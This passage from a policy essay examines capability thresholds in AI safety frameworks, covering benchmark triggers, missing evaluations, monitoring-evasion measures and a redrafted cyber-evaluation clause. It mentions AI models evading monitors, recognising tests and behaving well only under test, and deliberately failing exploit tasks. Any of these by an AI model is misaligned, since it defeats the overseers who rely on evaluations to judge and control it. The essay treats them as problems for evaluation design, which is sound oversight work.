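Laws are harder to update than company policies. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (they can extend this by another three). SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology less power. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change them. The European method suits a measure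 that drifts quickly. Requiring legislation, as California does, makes it harder for an agency to weaken the law quietly but leaves an outdated number in force for longer.

Companies can change their own policies whenever they like. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, and publishes each new version with a list of the changes. It would also help to apply the old and new wording to the last few models and publish any case where the results differ.

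### Benchmark scores written into company policies

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, used a benchmark score as a threshold in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. Once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Magic would begin evaluating its models for dangerous abilities. If it had not developed suitable evaluations by then, it would stop model development until they were ready.

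The rule was clear, and anyone with access to the model could check it. It also dealt with missing evidence better than most longer policies. Its weakness was the threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench. The benchmark keeps adding problems from recent programming contests, so 50% on one set does not imply the same skill as 50% on another. Contest problems are also an indirect guide to ability in hacking or biology. DeepSeek's R1 reached 65.9% on a later set in January 2025. If a company had set a similar trigger to catch unusually strong models, anyone could have downloaded a model that scored above it half a year later.

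xAI took a different course and dropped its draft capability thresholds before it published its final policy in August 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that September that xAI alone had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous abilities, but had not decided which scores would lead to a response. The final policy did contain numbers for how a deployed model behaves. It should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, for example. Such a limit is useful for checking safeguards, but a model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil all of them if someone steals it and removes the refusals.

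Both cases suggest that a score should be tied to a fixed set of tasks and a specific duty, with a rule for replacing the tasks. Dropping the score leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

### When a test saturates or the evidence is missing

If a model reaches the ceiling of a direct test, the test can still show that the model has crossed the threshold, but not by how much, so a higher threshold needs a harder test. Because building one may take months, a policy should require evaluators to start well before models solve every task in the existing test.

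The opposite problem arises when a company did not run a test, could not finish it or ran it under poor conditions. The lack of a valid result should not count as evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument for safety instead, but Anthropic does not commit to doing this alone and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. A narrower rule, which is easier to apply, is to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if nobody has a valid result. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it applied its strictest protections to Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability.

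The drawback is that some harmless models will be under heavy safeguards until they can be tested. This usually just delays an external release, which is tolerable. With a hard limit on training, however, the wait could stop valuable work for months, so the policy should include a way for developers to get a test done quickly.

### Kaplan's three measures

In a November post, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but had "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric". Four days later, Kaplan responded to OpenAI's proposal. According to oaoage's summary, Anthropic will track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It will also share data with OpenAI and others, and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree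 on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that the evaluators could include people embedded in the companies as well as independent testers.

This is a better set than any single number, since two of the three measures concern particular dangers. But all three can drift.

Overall capability is a general index, with the faults already described. It is in the set to show that something has changed and that someone should look closer.

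A model's measured ability to evade monitoring depends on the monitor. If a company improves its monitor, the model's evasion score falls even though the model is no less skilled, and the next model may look safe by comparison. Evaluators can correct for this by testing every model against both an old monitor and the current one. They can't so easily correct for a model that recognises a test and behaves well. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase, which would make a low evasion score weaker evidence that a model can't evade monitoring.

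AI's contribution to research is the measure closest to Anthropic's threshold, and it is the hardest to measure well. One approach asks staff how much faster they work with AI. Fewer of them will remember working without it, and they will be able to make the comparison for a shrinking share of their work. Another approach measures the pace of progress, which requires a scale of capability. Part of the argument that Anthropic had doubled its pace is that its ECI progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before. Measured this way, AI's contribution to research is affected by any drift in the ECI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities such research relies on are also becoming harder to measure.

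The outside evaluators may therefore matter more than the choice of measures. They can ask what changed in training, watch research staff at work and choose tests the company did not expect. They need access before release to do this, and some say in deciding when an alarm counts.

### Arguments for a simpler rule

The drafting choices above would make policies longer and testing more expensive. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that policies give them. If the direct tests are poor, a reader could reasonably ask why anyone should prefer them to a simple index score.

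Cost is a weak argument against testing hacking ability directly. Runs in the UK AI Security Institute's 50-million-token tests cost about $10 on average, so one pass through 200 tasks costs about $2,000 in computation. Skilled staff and new tasks cost far more, but companies can share those costs by paying for a common evaluator. The argument against direct testing is stronger for biology, because a study with novices in a laboratory takes months, and the company may have a better model by the time it ends. Policies on biology therefore have to rely more on cheap automated tests with wide margins, and on safeguards that apply until the study is finished.

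A threshold based on judgement is easier to bend than one based on a number. A company can interpret "significantly more capable" in any way it can defend, and it may be under pressure from competitors about to release their own models. Larsen and colleagues make this argument for a limit on perplexity, which they consider harder to game than a promise to write "a viable safety case". They also note that Pachocki named nobody to adjudicate. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have written that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September even though this hurt its position against competitors, which shows that a company can act on its own judgement. But according to The Rupture Brief, their essay names no outside verifier, so rivals have to take OpenAI's word for what happened. The remedy is to write down the tests, conditions and pass marks before the results come in and give the decision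 to someone who doesn't profit from the release.

Rivals need something they can verify about each other. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for this purpose, and Cotra calls it a natural metric for setting limits. Even a crude shared number is worth having, provided it can only add to companies' duties. Two companies might agree that any model whose loss falls below a certain level gets outside testing, while each remains bound to test its other models for dangerous abilities. They would first have to agree on a text for measuring loss.

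*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is about limits on research computing, but its three checks for a definition are also useful for thresholds. The definition should still work when companies reframe their activities to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. It should also err towards including harmless cases, because missing a dangerous one is worse.

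Erring in that direction causes false alarms, which become more common as triggers are added. If a policy has six triggers, and each fires wrongly for 10% of harmless models, about 47% of harmless models will set off at least one (assuming the triggers are independent). A company that has to run a month-long evaluation for half its harmless updates will look for ways around the policy. The solution is to run a short test before the long one wherever possible, and to drop any trigger that never catches a model the others would have missed.

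### A weak clause, redrafted

Here is an invented example of a common type of clause: "We will repeat our full cyber evaluation when a model's capability index rises by 5 points."

It leaves out the index version, the comparison model, the test conditions and what happens after the test. A company that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor could gain 4 points any number of times without testing. A replacement might read as follows, with figures invented to fit the earlier constructed example.

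1. **Threshold.** A model reaches the threshold if it can build working exploits, without human help, for at least 20% of the kinds of flaw represented in the evaluator's private set of 200 tasks.
2. **Conditions.** The evaluator switches off the model's safeguards and gives it the tools listed in the annex and 50 million tokens per task. If success is still rising at that limit, the evaluator also tests a larger budget that an attacker could afford.
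3. **Short test.** The company runs 20 similar tasks on every new version of a model, under the same conditions.
4. **Full test.** The evaluator runs all 200 tasks before the company releases a version, or uses it widely inside the company, if any of the following applies:
   - it scores 143 or more on version 2 of the index;
   - it solves two or more tasks in the short test;
   - the company has changed its post-training methods, or added training on security work, since the last full test;
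   - it will have tools or a token budget that the last full test did not cover;
   - more than six months have passed since the last full test;
   - an incident suggests an ability that the last full test did not find.
5. **Limits of the index.** A score below 143 does not excuse a version from any other part of this clause. The figure of 143 expires after six months, or earlier if the publisher changes the index or the monitoring alarm fires. Until the evaluator sets a new figure, every new version gets the full test.
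6. **Result.** If the model solves 30 tasks or fewer, it is below the threshold. If it solves 40 or more, it has reached it. If it solves 31 to 39, or if there is no valid result, the company treats it as having reached the threshold until a larger test settles the matter.
7. **Replacement.** The evaluator replaces leaked tasks, and begins a harder set once any model solves 120.
8. **Control.** The evaluator decides how this clause applies and publishes its reasons. The company can't change the tasks, conditions or pass marks for a model after seeing its results.

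The pass mark is 30 because a model whose true success rate was exactly 20% would solve 30 tasks or fewer less than 5% of the time. The short test is rougher. It would send that model to the full test about 93% of the time, but would also send about a quarter of models with a true rate of 5%.

Suppose the company fully tested a model in January, and the model scored 138 on the index and solved 8 of the 200 tasks. In September the company wants to release a successor that scores 142. It trained the successor with a lot of reinforcement learning on finding flaws in code.

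| | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Index rises from 138 to 142 | Less than 5 points, so no test | Below 143, which excuses nothing |
| New training on security work | Not considered | Full test |
| Eight months since the last full test | Not considered | Full test |
| Short test | None | Solves 5 of 20, so full test |
| Full test | None | Solves 60 of 200 |
| Outcome | Ordinary release | Threshold reached, safeguards required |

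One more index point would have triggered the old clause, but the model might still have passed. Suppose it succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, as in the UK AI Security Institute's example. An evaluator who was free to choose the budget and picked the smaller one would have seen about 10 successes in 200 attempts and passed the model.

The new clause also requires tests and safeguards for some models that don't need them. A version with the same index score and no new security training would still get a full test because of the eight-month gap. If it solved 12 tasks, the company would have spent perhaps $2,000 on computation and some staff time to learn that nothing had changed. A model with a true solve rate of 15% would solve more than 30 tasks nearly half the time, and the company would then have to add safeguards that the model didn't strictly need.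 Expanding the set to 800 tasks would raise the pass mark from 15% to between 17% and 18%, so many of those models would avoid the extra safeguards.

The redraft would still miss a model that deliberately failed the exploit tasks, and it might miss one whose user had better tools than the annex lists. The trigger for new training methods also depends on the company telling the evaluator what it changed, so the evaluator needs access to training records and the right to run a full test on any model, even one that no trigger has selected.
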